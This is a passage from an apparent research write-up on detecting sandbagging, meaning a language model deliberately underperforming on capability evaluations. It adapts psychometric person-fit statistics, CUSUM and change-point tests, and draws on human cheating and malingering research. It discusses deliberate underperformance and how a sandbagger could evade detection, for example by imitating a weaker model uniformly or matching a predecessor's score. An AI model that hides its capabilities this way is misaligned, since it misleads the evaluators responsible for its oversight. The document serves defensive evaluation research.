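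l_z − γ · (l_z² − 1) / 12

where γ is the skewness of W, calculated from the item probabilities. For l_z, γ is usually negative, so the formula moves extreme negative values back towards zero. Used alone, though, it makes l_z flag even fewer test-takers, when in practice l_z usually flags too few already.

Gorney and colleagues applied the skew correction to l_z* and recalculated γ to match. In the five-item example, this makes γ about −1.1 and the corrected statistic −2.7, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 330. That is surprisingly close to one in 720 for such a short test.

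Their simulation covered a million response patterns at each test length. Some of the test-takers guessed on the easiest sixth of the items, with a 20% chance of getting each one right. A model that deliberately failed easy questions would behave similarly. The table gives the share of the test-takers who guessed that were flagged at a 1% cutoff.

| Items | l_z | l_z* | l_z* with skew correction |
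|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 19% | 14% |
| 36 | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| 72 | 64% | 70% | 69% |

The uncorrected l_z* detects more dishonest test-takers than the other versions, but partly because it also flags more honest ones than it should. Gorney and colleagues recommend it when the intended false-positive rate is 10% or more, and the skew-corrected version for lower rates. Test length affects detection much more than the choice of statistic does. On a 12-item test, even the best version misses four out of five dishonest test-takers.

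Sinharay also found a mistake in how people compute l_z*. Snijders's paper includes a formula that shifts the mean of W when the evaluator uses certain ability estimates, such as one that assumes in advance that abilities follow a bell curve. Textbooks and software adopted the shift, but Sinharay shows that it is unnecessary and can cause false alarms. In simulated 12-item tests with one common type of ability estimate, l_z* with the shift flagged 1.6% of honest test-takers at the 1% level and 5.5% at the 5% level. Without the shift, it flagged 1.2% and 4.2%. At 72 items the difference was small.

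All these corrections assume that the item parameters are known and the IRT model is correct, which is risky for a benchmark calibrated on only about two hundred language models. An evaluator can avoid relying on the normal distribution by simulating honest response patterns from the fitted IRT model, but this still assumes that the IRT model is correct. Comparing the suspect model with real language models assumes less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by setting their l_z cutoff at the 10th percentile of 171 models. The comparison is fair only if the suspect model, when honest, would answer much like those models.

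### Other person-fit indices

Psychometricians have proposed more than 40 person-fit indices. Meijer and Sijtsma (2001) conclude in *Methodology Review* that sound methods exist for the 1PL, where exact calculations like the one above are possible. Under other IRT models, most indices don't follow their theoretical distributions on short and moderately long tests, so the problem with cutoffs isn't limited to l_z.

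Outfit and infit, which are popular with users of the 1PL, work with squared differences between actual and expected answers:

Outfit = (1/n) · Σ (X − p)² / pq

Infit = Σ (X − p)² / Σ pq

Outfit and infit should both be around 1 for an honest test-taker. Outfit is very sensitive to surprising answers on very easy or very hard items, because pq is small there. Infit gives more weight to items near the test-taker's ability. In the five-item example, 11100 has an outfit of 0.35 and an infit of 0.43, while 00111 has an outfit of 4.9 and an infit of 3.2. A common rule of thumb is to flag values above 1.3.

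The caution indices compare answers with item popularity, the share of test-takers who pass each item. Sato's original index from 1975 takes the covariance between a test-taker's answers and item popularity, and divides it by the covariance for a perfect Guttman pattern with the same score. The index is one minus this ratio, so it is 0 for a perfect pattern and rises as the answers depart from it. A modified version rescales the index to run from 0 to 1. Tatsuoka's extended caution indices use probabilities from an IRT model, and the corrections by Gorney and colleagues also work for two of these.

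U3 and H^T can be calculated without an IRT model. U3 resembles the modified caution index but uses the logarithm of the odds of passing each item, so failing an item that 99% of test-takers pass counts for more. It is 0 for a perfect Guttman pattern and 1 for the reverse. H^T measures how well a test-taker's answers agree with those of all the other test-takers, and low or negative values are suspicious. These indices look attractive when an evaluator has only a few dozen models to compare, which may be enough to estimate how often models pass each item but not the item's discrimination. They still need a comparison group that resembles the suspected model.

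*Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics* compares four indices on a simulated test with 50 items and 500 test-takers. When 50 weaker test-takers cheated on the ten hardest items, the modified caution index flagged 86% of them, l_z 80%, outfit 74% and infit 66%. But the caution index also flagged 7.8% of the honest test-takers, against 1.6% for l_z, so its higher detection rate may just reflect a looser cutoff. When 50 test-takers instead failed all the last ten items, again the hardest, l_z flagged the most of them (78%) and infit the fewest (42%).

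*Person Fit Statistics*, a defence of infit and outfit, raises a more basic objection to judging patterns by their probability. It argues that an improbable pattern is not necessarily misleading, and that misfit matters to the extent that it disturbs the ability estimate. I think this is right for the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model that misses three trivial items on a 200-item test might have a very improbable pattern, but its score would be only 1.5 percentage points too low. Still, a small misfit would be a reason to investigate even if the score had barely changed, because it could be part of a larger problem.

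### Testing for a known kind of misbehaviour

Person-fit statistics such as l_z look for any departure from the IRT model. If an evaluator has a specific suspicion, a likelihood-ratio test can do much better. It compares the probability of the answers under two explicit models:

LR = P(answers if misbehaving) / P(answers if honest)

When the statistical models of normal answering and of misbehaviour are both fully specified, no test with the same false-positive rate detects more of the misbehaviour than the likelihood-ratio test (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

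Suppose a biology test has 200 items, ten of them on one laboratory technique, and an honest model would pass each item with a probability of 0.8. The evaluator suspects that the model is hiding its knowledge of the technique and would pass those ten with a probability of only 0.4. It passes four of them. Each pass is half as probable under the suspicion as under honesty, and each failure is three times as probable, so

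LR = (0.4/0.8)⁴ × (0.6/0.2)⁶ ≈ 46

A rule that flags four or fewer passes would catch 63% of such sandbaggers and only 0.6% of honest models. If the evaluator computed l_z over all 200 items, the ten suspicious items would lower it by only about 0.7 standard deviations on average. At the same false-positive rate, l_z would catch about 4% of the sandbaggers, even if the evaluator knew the model's true ability.

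However, the evaluator has to choose the ten items before looking at the answers. Testing 20 such topics with the same rule would flag about 12% of honest models on at least one topic. The 0.4 is also a guess, and a model might hide its knowledge in a different way.

A less demanding version estimates one ability from the suspected items and another from the rest, then tests whether the two are equal. The evaluator doesn't have to guess how badly the model will perform on the suspected items. Sinharay recommends a refined likelihood-ratio test of this kind when the evaluator expects a particular violation. But a model with a real gap in its knowledge of the technique would give answers that look the same as those of a model hiding that knowledge. Sinharay advises using person-fit statistics only with other evidence when investigating test fraud.

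### When the calibration data contain misbehaviour

Every statistic here depends on an estimate of how honest test-takers answer. That estimate is wrong if some of the test-takers in the calibration data answered dishonestly.

Suppose 80% of the calibration models answer a virology item honestly and pass it 80% of the time, while the other 20% hide their knowledge and pass it 20% of the time. The overall pass rate is 68%, so the item looks harder than it is. When a new model fails it on purpose, the failure looks less surprising than it should. If every calibration model hid the same knowledge to the same degree, person-fit statistics would score the same behavior in a new model as normal.

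Calibration can hide such an effect almost completely. *CurveShift* (2026) simulated newer AI models that did better on hard items than their general ability would predict, by 0.5 on the ability scale. An ordinary 2PL fitted to all the data, followed by a check for unexpectedly good answers, recovered an effect of only 0.016. The fit hid the effect by making the newer models look generally more able and the hard items look easier and more discriminating. The estimate's narrow margin of error would have given false reassurance. To avoid this, *CurveShift* estimates ability from the easy and medium items alone and holds the discriminations fixed. An evaluator could similarly estimate a model's ability from items it has no reason to fail, if it is clear which items those are.

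One could also remove the flagged test-takers and recalibrate, repeating until nothing changes. But the first flags come from the distorted calibration, so the process may not end at the right answer.

Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, instead fit honest and aberrant test-takers at the same time. Their mixture model assumes that a share π of the test-takers is aberrant, so the probability of any response pattern is

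P(pattern) = (1 − π) · P(pattern if honest) + π · P(pattern if aberrant)

The fitting procedure estimates π along with the item parameters. Patterns that look aberrant then have less influence on the picture of honest behaviour. For each test-taker, the model also gives the odds of being aberrant:

posterior odds = π / (1 − π) × LR

The probability that a flagged model is sandbagging depends on how common sandbagging is, as well as on the model's answers. In the biology example, the likelihood ratio was 46, so the probability is about 84% if 10% of models hide this kind of knowledge and about 32% if only 1% do.

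Braeken and van Laar tested the method on simulated questionnaires with eight items and four answer options. Between 0 and 20% of respondents answered at random. When some did, the ordinary IRT model, which doesn't account for random answering, underestimated the discriminations by about 13% on average, while the mixture model had almost no bias. Of the respondents the mixture model flagged, 80% were answering at random, compared with 75% for the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. The gap was wider, 78% against 65%, when only 10% of respondents answered at random. When nobody did, the mixture model flagged no one in 90% of datasets, while the ordinary test flagged about 6% of respondents.

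These gains are useful but modest, and Braeken and van Laar say that neither method is accurate enough to decide high-stakes individual cases by itself. Random answering is also easy to specify mathematically, since every option has the same probability. Sandbagging has no standard form, so a mixture model that assumes the wrong one could miss it. The smallest simulated dataset had 1,000 respondents, several times the number of language models in the safety calibration by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. With so few language models, the estimate of π could be very uncertain. Many of them also share training data or a developer, so they may well hide the same things.

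## What adaptive selection and uniform concealment do to detection

Person-fit statistics get most of their evidence from failures on items that a test-taker should find easy. Adaptive selection shortens a test but rarely gives such items, so it removes much of the evidence of selective sandbagging. Uniform sandbagging is even harder to detect. If a capable model answers every item as a weaker honest model would, its pattern of answers won't look unusual under any statistic.

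### Why l_z loses power in an adaptive test

Under the 2PL, the weight that W, the numerator of l_z, gives each item is

log(p/q) = a(θ − b)

It is close to zero for the well-matched items that an adaptive test picks. The table shows the trade-off for items with a discrimination of 1.5.

| Chance of passing, p | Information about ability | Weight, log(p/q) | Change in W if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
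| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.20 | −1.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 2.94 | −2.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4.60 | −4.55 |

If every item has p = 0.5, every pattern of n answers has the same probability, (1/2)ⁿ. Failing the first 20 of 40 items and passing the rest is as likely as alternating between passes and failures. The numerator and denominator of l_z are both zero, so the statistic is undefined.

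Real item banks never match a test-taker perfectly, but the problem remains when the match is poor. Under the 2PL, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is the θ at which Σ a(X − p) = 0. Putting the weight a(θ − b) into W and using this fact makes the θ term disappear:

W = −Σ a · b · (X − p)

For the same reason, adding a constant to every difficulty leaves W unchanged, so W depends only on how the difficulties differ from one another. If all the items are equally difficult, W is zero whichever ones the model fails, even if it had a 70% chance of passing each. Once the estimate settles, an adaptive test picks items from a narrow band of difficulty, so most of what l_z can still detect comes from the badly matched items at the start.

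Guessing changes the numbers a little. On a four-option item with a guessing parameter of 0.25, information peaks where p is about 0.68 and the weight is 0.77. But if every item has a p near that value, all patterns with the same number of passes are still about equally likely.

Simulations confirm that the usual cutoffs don't apply to adaptive tests. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (1999), in *The null distribution of person-fit statistics for conventional and adaptive tests*, found that both l_z and its corrected version, l_z*, departed from their theoretical distributions in adaptive tests. They also tried replacing the theoretical distribution with one simulated from the test-taker's estimated ability, but this was problematic too. In most cases, l_z and l_z* had similar detection rates.

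Adaptive selection seems to interfere less with response-pattern checks when items award partial credit. In *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (2000), van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer simulated adaptive tests whose items had four possible scores. A cutoff meant to flag 2.5% of honest test-takers flagged 0.7% on a 20-item test and 1.8% on a 30-item test. They suggest that an item with several score levels works like several right-or-wrong items, which makes the test effectively longer. This is mildly encouraging for agent tasks that award credit for intermediate steps.

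### Cumulative sums

Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer addressed the problem by looking at the order of the answers. A run of failures is suspicious even if every item was well matched to the test-taker's ability, because an honest test-taker with a 50% chance on each item rarely fails nine in a row. They borrowed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from factory quality control, where engineers use it to detect when a machine starts to drift.

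The procedure keeps two running totals, both starting at zero. After each item:

1. Subtract the probability of passing from the actual score, giving X − p.
2. Add the result to the upper total, C⁺. If this makes C⁺ negative, reset it to zero.
3. Add the same result to the lower total, C⁻. If this makes C⁻ positive, reset it to zero.
4. Flag the test-taker if C⁺ rises above an upper bound or C⁻ falls below a lower one.

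Suppose a model passes two of its first three items and then starts failing everything. The test gives it easier items, so p stays near 0.5.

| Item | p | Answer | X − p | C⁺ | C⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | pass | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | fail | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 | pass | +0.50 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | fail | −0.60 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 0.55 | fail | −0.55 | 0 | −1.20 |
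| 6 | 0.50 | fail | −0.50 | 0 | −1.70 |
| 7 | 0.55 | fail | −0.55 | 0 | −2.25 |
| 8 | 0.50 | fail | −0.50 | 0 | −2.75 |

The bounds have to come from simulation, because single right-or-wrong answers are far from normally distributed. Wan and Keller (2023), in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, simulated 10,000 honest examinees on a fixed 40-item test, repeated this 100 times, and set each bound so that 2.5% of examinees would cross it. Their version divides every step by the test length, so its bounds of ±0.114 equal ±4.56 on the table's scale. To cross that bound, the model would have to fail four more items with p = 0.5, for nine failures in a row. An adaptive test would need its own simulation.

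An evaluator can compute p from the ability estimate before each item or from the final estimate. The first option allows checks during the test, but early estimates are poor. The final estimate is more accurate but comes too late to change the test.

Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2001), in *CUSUM-Based Person-Fit Statistics for Adaptive Testing*, also grouped the items into blocks, which let them derive cutoffs from theory. The false-positive rates were close to the intended ones as long as the blocks were not too small or too few, and the CUSUM methods detected more misfitting test-takers than other person-fit statistics did. But their earlier report, *Person fit based on statistical process control in an adaptive testing environment* (1998), compared eight CUSUM statistics and found that detection rates varied with the type of aberrant responding.

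A sandbagging model that stops trying halfway through a test produces a long run of failures, but one that hides its knowledge of virology fails only the virology items. If those items are scattered through the test, the model's correct answers to the other items keep pulling C⁻ back towards zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect CUSUM to catch it.

Even a long run of failures can escape detection, because the failures also lower the ability estimate. Wan and Keller simulated an examinee with a true ability of 1.22 who performed far below that level on the first ten items. The examinee failed the first nine, and the estimated ability for the whole test was −0.06. Nine failures on those items were not very surprising at that ability, so C⁻ reached only −0.105, just inside the bound of −0.114. If C⁻ had been computed at the true ability, it would have crossed the bound at the seventh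 item and reached −0.161 by the ninth. The examinee did cross the upper bound near the end of the test, because normal answers looked too good for the lowered estimate.

### Change-point tests

CUSUM works best if the evaluator knows the test-taker's ability before and after the change, which is rarely the case. A change-point test estimates both. It splits the test after item j, fits one ability to the first part and another to the second, and asks how much better two abilities explain the answers than one:

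L_j = 2 · [ℓ(items 1 to j) + ℓ(items j + 1 to n) − ℓ(all items)]

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood at the ability that best fits those items. The evaluator computes L_j for every split in roughly the middle 70% of the test and takes the largest value. Trying many splits makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so a 5% false-positive rate requires a cutoff of 8.85, compared with 3.84 if the evaluator had chosen one split in advance.

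Suppose a test has 40 equally difficult items, and a model passes 15 of the first 20 and 5 of the last 20. W is zero, so l_z can't detect anything. The split after item 20 gives L = 10.5, which is above the 5% cutoff. (In a real adaptive test the items would also get easier after the drop.)

In *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Sinharay (2016) proposed three statistics of this kind and compared them with four existing ones in simulations. The version above detected abrupt changes better than several CUSUM statistics did.

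A later paper, Sinharay (2017), *Some Remarks on Applications of Tests for Detecting a Change Point*, applied the test to real data from about 70,000 people who had taken an adaptive licensing exam in health care, with between 60 and 250 items each. The 5% cutoff flagged 5.6% of them and the 1% cutoff flagged 1.2%, barely more than chance would produce. A much stricter cutoff of 16.1, chosen so that about one flag in five would be false, flagged 0.8%, or roughly 560 people. Among them, one person's estimated ability fell from −0.1 to −4.5 partway through the exam, and another's rose from 0.4 to 4.5. Sinharay attributes the drops to tiredness or lack of time. Language models don't tire in the human sense, but an agent that runs out of its token budget could produce the same drop, so a flag would still need investigation.

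An evaluator who suspects a particular topic can reorder the answers afterwards so that the suspected items come first. Hiding that topic then creates a change point at a known place. Sinharay did this with a non-adaptive licensing test of 170 items, of which 61 had leaked. The change-point test flagged 16 of the 48 possible cheaters the licensing organisation had already identified. For those 16, the estimated change fell between items 58 and 66, close to the true boundary at item 62. The test located the change well, but its detection was modest because it missed the other 32.

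### What a few easy items would buy

The evaluator can also put back some of the easy items that adaptive selection leaves out. To do this, they run the adaptive test as usual and add a fixed set of items that a model of the estimated ability should nearly always pass.

Suppose there are ten such items, each with p = 0.95 at the estimated ability, and the answers are independent given ability. An honest model should fail 0.5 of them on average. The probability of three or more failures is

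1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 · 0.05 · 0.95⁹ − 45 · 0.05² · 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.012

A rule that flags three or more failures would therefore flag about 1.2% of honest models. It would flag a sandbagger that passed these items only 60% of the time with 83% probability. The calculation is exact, so it also avoids the errors that come from using a normal approximation for l_z on short tests.

With a discrimination of 1.5, the ten items provide 1.07 units of information about ability, slightly less than two well-matched items would, but they also provide a check that the adaptive items can't. Ten extra multiple-choice questions cost almost nothing to run, while ten extra agent tasks might be expensive, though easy tasks are often short.

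The items also have to cover the topics a model might hide. If only two of the ten concern virology and the model fails both on purpose, it reaches the cutoff only if it also fails at least one of the other eight, which happens 34% of the time when it attempts them honestly. The rule is also sensitive to calibration errors. If the true chance of passing each item is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the rule flags 7% of honest models. It makes sense to use items that many models have already passed.

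Concealment weakens this check in the same way it weakened CUSUM. If underperformance on the rest of the test lowers the estimated ability by one unit, an item with a discrimination of 1.5 that had p = 0.95 now has p = 0.81. Three or more failures out of ten then have a probability of 29%, which is no reason for suspicion. A tester can instead estimate ability from items outside the suspected topic, or use a robust estimation method, which Wan and Keller mention as a way to limit the influence of aberrant answers. Neither approach will help if the model underperforms on the whole test.

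### The identification limit

Let x be the full record of a test, meaning the items given and the answers. Let P(x | θ′) be the probability that an honest model with ability θ′ produces that record. Suppose a model with a higher ability, θ, answers so that it produces each possible record x with probability P(x | θ′).

Any detection rule, however complicated, amounts to a function φ(x) giving the probability that the evaluator flags record x. The share of these sandbaggers that the rule flags is

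Σ φ(x) · P(x | θ′)

The same sum gives the share of honest models with ability θ′ that the rule flags. So no rule based only on the record can flag the sandbagger more often than the honest weaker model. A rule with a 5% false-positive rate at ability θ′ catches 5% of the sandbaggers.

The argument doesn't depend on the 2PL or any other IRT model being correct. A longer test doesn't help, and neither does an adaptive one, because the algorithm chooses each item from the earlier answers and so treats the two models identically. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every response pattern, so an evaluator who put the probability of concealment at 10% before the test should still put it at 10% afterward.

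Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the same point informally when they say that uniform sandbagging can resemble ordinary behaviour at another ability level. For that to happen, a model that underperforms on every item must also fail the right share of items at each level of difficulty. Suppose a model with a true ability of 1.5 is imitating one at −0.5, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The table shows how often it must deliberately miss an item it would otherwise have got right.

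| Item difficulty | Honest chance of passing at 1.5 | Chance of passing at −0.5 | Right answers to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 18% | 78% |
| 2 | 32% | 2% | 93% |

The model needs a fairly good idea of which questions a weaker model would find hard. A cruder sandbagger might replace half of its right answers with wrong ones regardless of difficulty, and would then pass the three kinds of item 50%, 41% and 16% of the time. No honest model under this 2PL would have those pass rates, because one with a 50% chance on the easiest item would pass the middle one only about 2% of the time. Given enough items spread over the range of difficulty, person-fit statistics should detect this cruder sandbagging quite easily, even though it is uniform.

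When a sandbagging model imitates a weaker honest model imperfectly, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most δ. Here δ is half the sum, over all possible records, of the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities of producing each record. A longer test usually makes δ larger, so adding items helps detect a model that imitates weaker ones badly.

Evaluators can record more than whether each answer is correct, such as which wrong option a model picks or where that option appears in the list. This adds information to the record x and makes imitation harder, but the proof still applies if the model imitates those features too. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), which studies the positions of chosen answers, acknowledges that a sophisticated enough sandbagger could in principle match both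 the accuracy and the distribution of responses.

The same limit applies to detecting selective sandbagging if some honest models lack the knowledge that a sandbagging model hides, for instance because their developers removed virology from the training data.

### Information that can break the tie

An evaluator needs something that differs between a strong model holding back and a weak model doing its best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues arrange their checks by the outside information each requires. For selective sandbagging, they use person-fit, which needs only the item parameters. For uniform sandbagging, they need an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. They give the model a 40-item test and flag it if its estimated ability has shifted by more than the smallest difference a test of that length can resolve.

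A simple version of the calculation divides the drop in ability by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates. With forty well-matched items of discrimination 1.5 in each test, both standard errors are 0.21 and the combined one is 0.30. A drop of about 0.5 would be significant at the 5% level. The drop from 1.5 to −0.5 for the model in the table would be nearly seven combined standard errors.

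Comparing a model's score with its earlier scores works only if the model was trying the first time. A model that has sandbagged since its first evaluation has a stable record, and a newly trained model has no record. For a new model, its predecessor's score is a partial substitute, since a large fall in one dangerous capability would be strange in a model that had improved at everything else. But a sandbagging model could avoid suspicion by deliberately scoring at its predecessor's level.

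A third check from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compares a model's answers item by item with stored answers from the model it is supposed to be. They designed it to catch a provider that has swapped one model for another of equal ability. If the stored answers came from a sandbagging model, its new answers would match them and the check would not detect the sandbagging.

Related tests can help when there are no earlier results known to be honest. Suppose that general biology ability and virology ability follow a joint normal distribution across honest models, with correlation r, and that both are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with a general biology ability of 2 should then have a virology ability of about 2r, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If r is 0.9, a feigned virology ability of −0.5 is more than five standard deviations below expectation. If r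 is 0.6, it is only about two below, and roughly one in 60 honest models with the same general biology ability would score that low by chance. The comparison is therefore weaker when the correlation is lower, and it fails if the model holds back on both tests.

Elicitation differs because it changes the conditions under which the model answers. The proof assumes that the strong model imitates the weak one under the conditions of the test, and doesn't cover what happens after a new prompt or further training. If a small amount of training on unrelated questions raised the virology score from 40% to 80%, the first score could hardly have been the model's best. A gain from training on virology itself would be more ambiguous, since the training might have taught the model something it didn't know. If the score doesn't change, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is unable to do better or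 the elicitation was too weak.

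## Evidence from human examinees: cheating, low effort and feigned inability

A check based on answers alone can catch a sandbagging model only if the model imitates a weaker one imperfectly. Decades of research on human examinees give some idea of how well people can imitate someone less able. Cheating raises a score above the examinee's ability, while low effort and feigned inability (failing on purpose) lower it. Sandbagging is closest to feigned inability, but most detection research in educational testing concerns cheating, since few students gain anything from a bad exam result. Research on feigning comes mainly from disability claims and court cases, where a low score can bring money or a lighter sentence.

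### Cheating

Psychometricians use the term "item preknowledge" for cases where examinees have seen part of the test in advance. Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, point out that a group can undermine an adaptive test with a small item bank if each member memorises a few items and tells some friends. This is one reason many adaptive tests have banks of more than 1,000 items. Language models have a similar advantage when benchmark questions appear in their training data.

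If investigators know which items leaked, they can estimate an examinee's ability from the other items and check whether the results on the leaked ones are much better than that estimate predicts. Suppose the estimate gives an examinee a 50% chance of passing each of 20 leaked items, and the examinee passes 17. The probability of doing at least that well is about 0.0013, ignoring the error in the ability estimate.

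An evaluator can look for a hidden topic in the same way. But a testing programme can sometimes find its suspect items on a website, whereas the evaluator has to guess which topics a model would hide.

Tests for answer copying need a suspected source, such as the examinee at the next desk. Two good students will agree on most of the right answers, so these tests usually focus on identical wrong answers. If two examinees working independently both fail the same 20 four-option items, and the three wrong options are equally tempting, they should pick the same wrong option about 6.7 times. Sixteen or more matches would happen by chance in about one in 40,000 such pairs. Real wrong options are not equally tempting, and a common misconception produces innocent matches, so better methods estimate how often examinees of a given ability choose each option. Copying tests have little direct use against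 sandbagging, because a model can hide what it knows without copying answers.

Person-fit statistics need neither a list nor a source, but they do worse on real cheating. Gorney and colleagues applied them to the licensing exam that Sinharay used, on which the testing organisation had identified 48 likely cheaters. At a 1% cutoff, l_z* flagged 27% of the 48, but it also flagged 12% of the other 1,596 examinees, far more than the 1% the cutoff implies. Of the roughly 200 people flagged, 13 were among the 48. Gorney and colleagues suggest that some of the others may have cheated undetected or behaved unusually in another way. The Rasch model may also fit this exam imperfectly.

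### Low effort

Students who don't care about their result often guess quickly. Response-time methods therefore set a minimum plausible time for each item and treat anything faster as a guess. A more formal version models how long each person should take. Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents*, use a common one, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve with mean

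β − τ

where β is the time the item usually demands and τ is the examinee's speed. If an examinee's typical time on an item is 55 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, an answer after five seconds is nearly five standard deviations too fast.

Response times can also protect the calibration. Chen and colleagues report an earlier finding that the share of low-effort examinees l_z* detected fell from 96% to 76% when such examinees rose from 10% to 30% of the sample, because their answers distorted the item parameters. Their own method clusters examinees, calibrates the items on the group that seems to be trying, and then calculates l_z*. In simulations, this helped when the low-effort examinees had stopped trying on at least half the items.

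These methods work because people who don't try answer quickly, but people who pretend to be impaired tend to be slow. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a simple reaction-time experiment in which ordinary participants averaged 285 milliseconds and people told to feign an impairment averaged 886. A cutoff of 465 milliseconds caught 80% of the feigners and none of the ordinary participants, but it also misclassified 13% of patients with severe brain injuries. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a sandbagging model will answer quickly. A model's response time also depends on its hardware and the length of its reply. The number of tokens it spends on reasoning would be a closer equivalent to human response time, but we can't infer from the human results whether to look for too many or too few.

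#### Detection rates in simulations

Gorney and colleagues simulated examinees who guessed on the easiest items and cheats who knew the hardest items in advance and answered them correctly 90% of the time. The table compares how many of each group the skew-corrected l_z* flagged at a 1% cutoff.

| Behaviour | 12 items | 36 items | 72 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on the easiest sixth | 14% | 44% | 69% |
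| Guessing on the easiest third | 20% | 54% | 74% |
| Advance knowledge of the hardest sixth | 5% | 24% | 52% |
| Advance knowledge of the hardest third | 16% | 52% | 78% |

When only a sixth of the items were affected, low effort was easier to detect than cheating. This is probably because the simulated items allowed for lucky guesses, so a correct answer to a hard item was never very surprising, while a wrong answer to an easy one could be. On the longest test, doubling the number of affected easy items improved detection surprisingly little, probably because the extra wrong answers also lowered the ability estimate.

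The conditions favoured detection. Gorney and colleagues treated the item parameters as known and put all the misbehaviour on the easiest or hardest items, where it stands out most. They describe these conditions as extreme. A model hiding its ability in one topic, however, would usually fail items of mixed difficulty.

George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics in 2003 and found that H^T, which measures agreement with the other test-takers, did best. Linacre, in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, quotes his recommended cutoff of 0.22 but suggests that each dataset may need its own cutoff, set by a small simulation. *Adjusted Rasch person fit statistics* found that H^T clearly beat four Rasch-based statistics on simulated tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of ten items.

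#### Real people who try not to be caught

Studies that simulate low effort usually use random answers, which can be easy to detect. Anselmi, Colledani and Robusto (2019) report in *A Comparison of Classical and Modern Measures of Internal Consistency* that the fit statistics infit and outfit detected almost all simulated random responders when there were few of them and each gave many random answers.

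Careless answers are harder to detect when they come from real respondents rather than simulated ones. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, asked 357 German-speaking conscripts to watch a five-minute video and rate the speaker's personality on a 60-item questionnaire. One randomly chosen group answered carefully, another answered the last third of the items carelessly, and another answered all of them carelessly. The researchers told the careless groups to finish quickly without being caught.

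The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for several measures. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen careless respondent gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen careful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Careless on the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three absurd items, such as "I have never brushed my teeth" | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| l_z | 0.81 | 0.71 |
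| Infit | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Response time | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Consistency between halves of each scale | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| All effective statistical measures combined | 0.90 | 0.95 |

l_z did better when people were careless on only part of the questionnaire. This fits the difference between selective and uniform sandbagging, since a mixture of honest and careless answers is less consistent than carelessness throughout. Response time had the opposite strength. At a 5% false-positive rate, the combined measures caught 69% of the partly careless group and 73% of the fully careless one, compared with 35% and 47% for the absurd items.

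This suggests that combining several weak signals could help. However, the combined figures may be somewhat too high, because Goldammer and colleagues seem to have fitted the combination to the same people they tested it on. The result also may not carry over to sandbagging models. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, and the conscripts were trying to save effort, whereas a sandbagging model may put a lot of effort into getting a target number of questions wrong.

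### Feigned inability

Clinicians check for feigning with performance validity tests, which measure whether a patient is trying. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) distinguishes these from symptom validity tests, which look for implausible or exaggerated complaints. Older papers often call both "symptom validity tests".

#### Scores below chance

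The clearest evidence comes from tests with two options per item. Suppose a patient claims to have no memory of 50 pictures. The clinician shows each one next to a new picture and asks which the patient has seen before. Someone with no memory at all would guess, and should get about 25 right. This patient gets 15. The probability of guessing that badly is

P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(50, k) · 0.5⁵⁰, for k from 0 to 15, ≈ 0.003

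or about one in 300. The natural explanation is that the patient recognised many of the pictures and chose the wrong ones. At the usual 5% level, any score of 18 or less counts as significantly below chance.

Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a 20% significance level, which would raise the cutoff to 21. About 16% of people who guessed on every item would then fail. But a genuine patient usually remembers something and scores well above chance, so the real false-positive rate should be much lower.

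Pearson's *Use of the VIP Test in Forensic Assessment*, a chapter from a test publisher's manual, explains that a below-chance score is very strong evidence of feigning, but most malingerers never produce one. To look impaired, a person only has to do worse than healthy people, and a wide range of above-chance scores are low enough for that. The rate of below-chance scores also varies by test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment and found below-chance results less often on the Test of Memory Malingering than on the other two.

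Detection rates are higher in laboratory studies. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that checking for below-chance scores identifies 40 to 60% of people told to feign inability and clears about 95% of genuine performers. The detection rate depends on the feigners' strategy. About 40% of instructed feigners choose wrong answers. Another 45 to 50% realize that this would look suspicious and mix right and wrong answers, which puts their scores near chance.

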